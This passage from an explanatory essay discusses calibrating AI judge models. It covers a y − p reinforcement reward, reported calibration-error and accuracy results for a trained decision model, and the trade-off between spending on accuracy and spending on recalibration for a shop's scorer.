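These methods train models that answer questions, but a similar reward can train a scorer directly. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes such a reward for decision models. The model samples a verdict from its own probabilities and receives a reward of y − p, where y is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, and p is the probability the model gave it. A verdict given 95% probability therefore receives 0.05 if right and −0.95 if wrong. On average, this changes the model in the same direction as minimizing its Brier score would. TypeSafe says it trained Jev with reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions but has not published the details.

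Agnihotri and Kapoor's results suggest that training a judge to return probabilities can help even when recalibration is available. They compared their decision model with a judge that used a language model's ordinary output probabilities. On answers from a small model learning mathematics, the calibration error was 7.4 points for the decision model and 14.1 for the other judge. Both were built on the same 27-billion-parameter language model and recalibrated in the same way, so the difference came from how they produced their probabilities.

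The decision model's probabilities also served as a training reward. They raised the small model's accuracy from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as when the answer key provided the reward (76.9%), while random rewards had almost no effect. But the study only partly supported the hypothesis that the better-calibrated of the two judges would train the better model.

### The case for accuracy first

Someone with a fixed budget could reasonably skip calibration and spend it all on accuracy, since fewer errors leave less room for overconfidence. If C were right 95% of the time and still reported 95% confidence, it would match scorer A, and 1,000 verdicts would cost $250. Correcting only its confidence would leave the cost at $1,000.

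But a smaller improvement may not be enough. If its confidence stayed the same, C would need about 74% accuracy to match the Brier score recalibration would give it, and 80% to match the cost. Raising accuracy by 14 or 20 points is often difficult, while the shop can stop accepting C's verdicts today.

A stronger objection is that recalibration may not carry over to different problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted their formula on a broad set of mathematics problems. On problems that the small model usually failed, the judge gave its answers an average 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were. Afrin and Shihab found that Platt scaling fitted on one task often did harm on another. More accurate verdicts would still be useful where the confidence figures are miscalibrated, though accuracy can also fall on unfamiliar material.

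Labels may also be more useful as training examples. In Xie, Liu and Yao's experiment, training on correct answers removed most of a model's calibration error without a separate recalibration step. If the shop can retrain its scorer, it makes sense to use the first one or two hundred labels for an audit and recalibration, where extra labels soon stop helping, and most of the rest for training. It should still keep some randomly chosen items out of the training data to audit the retrained scorer.
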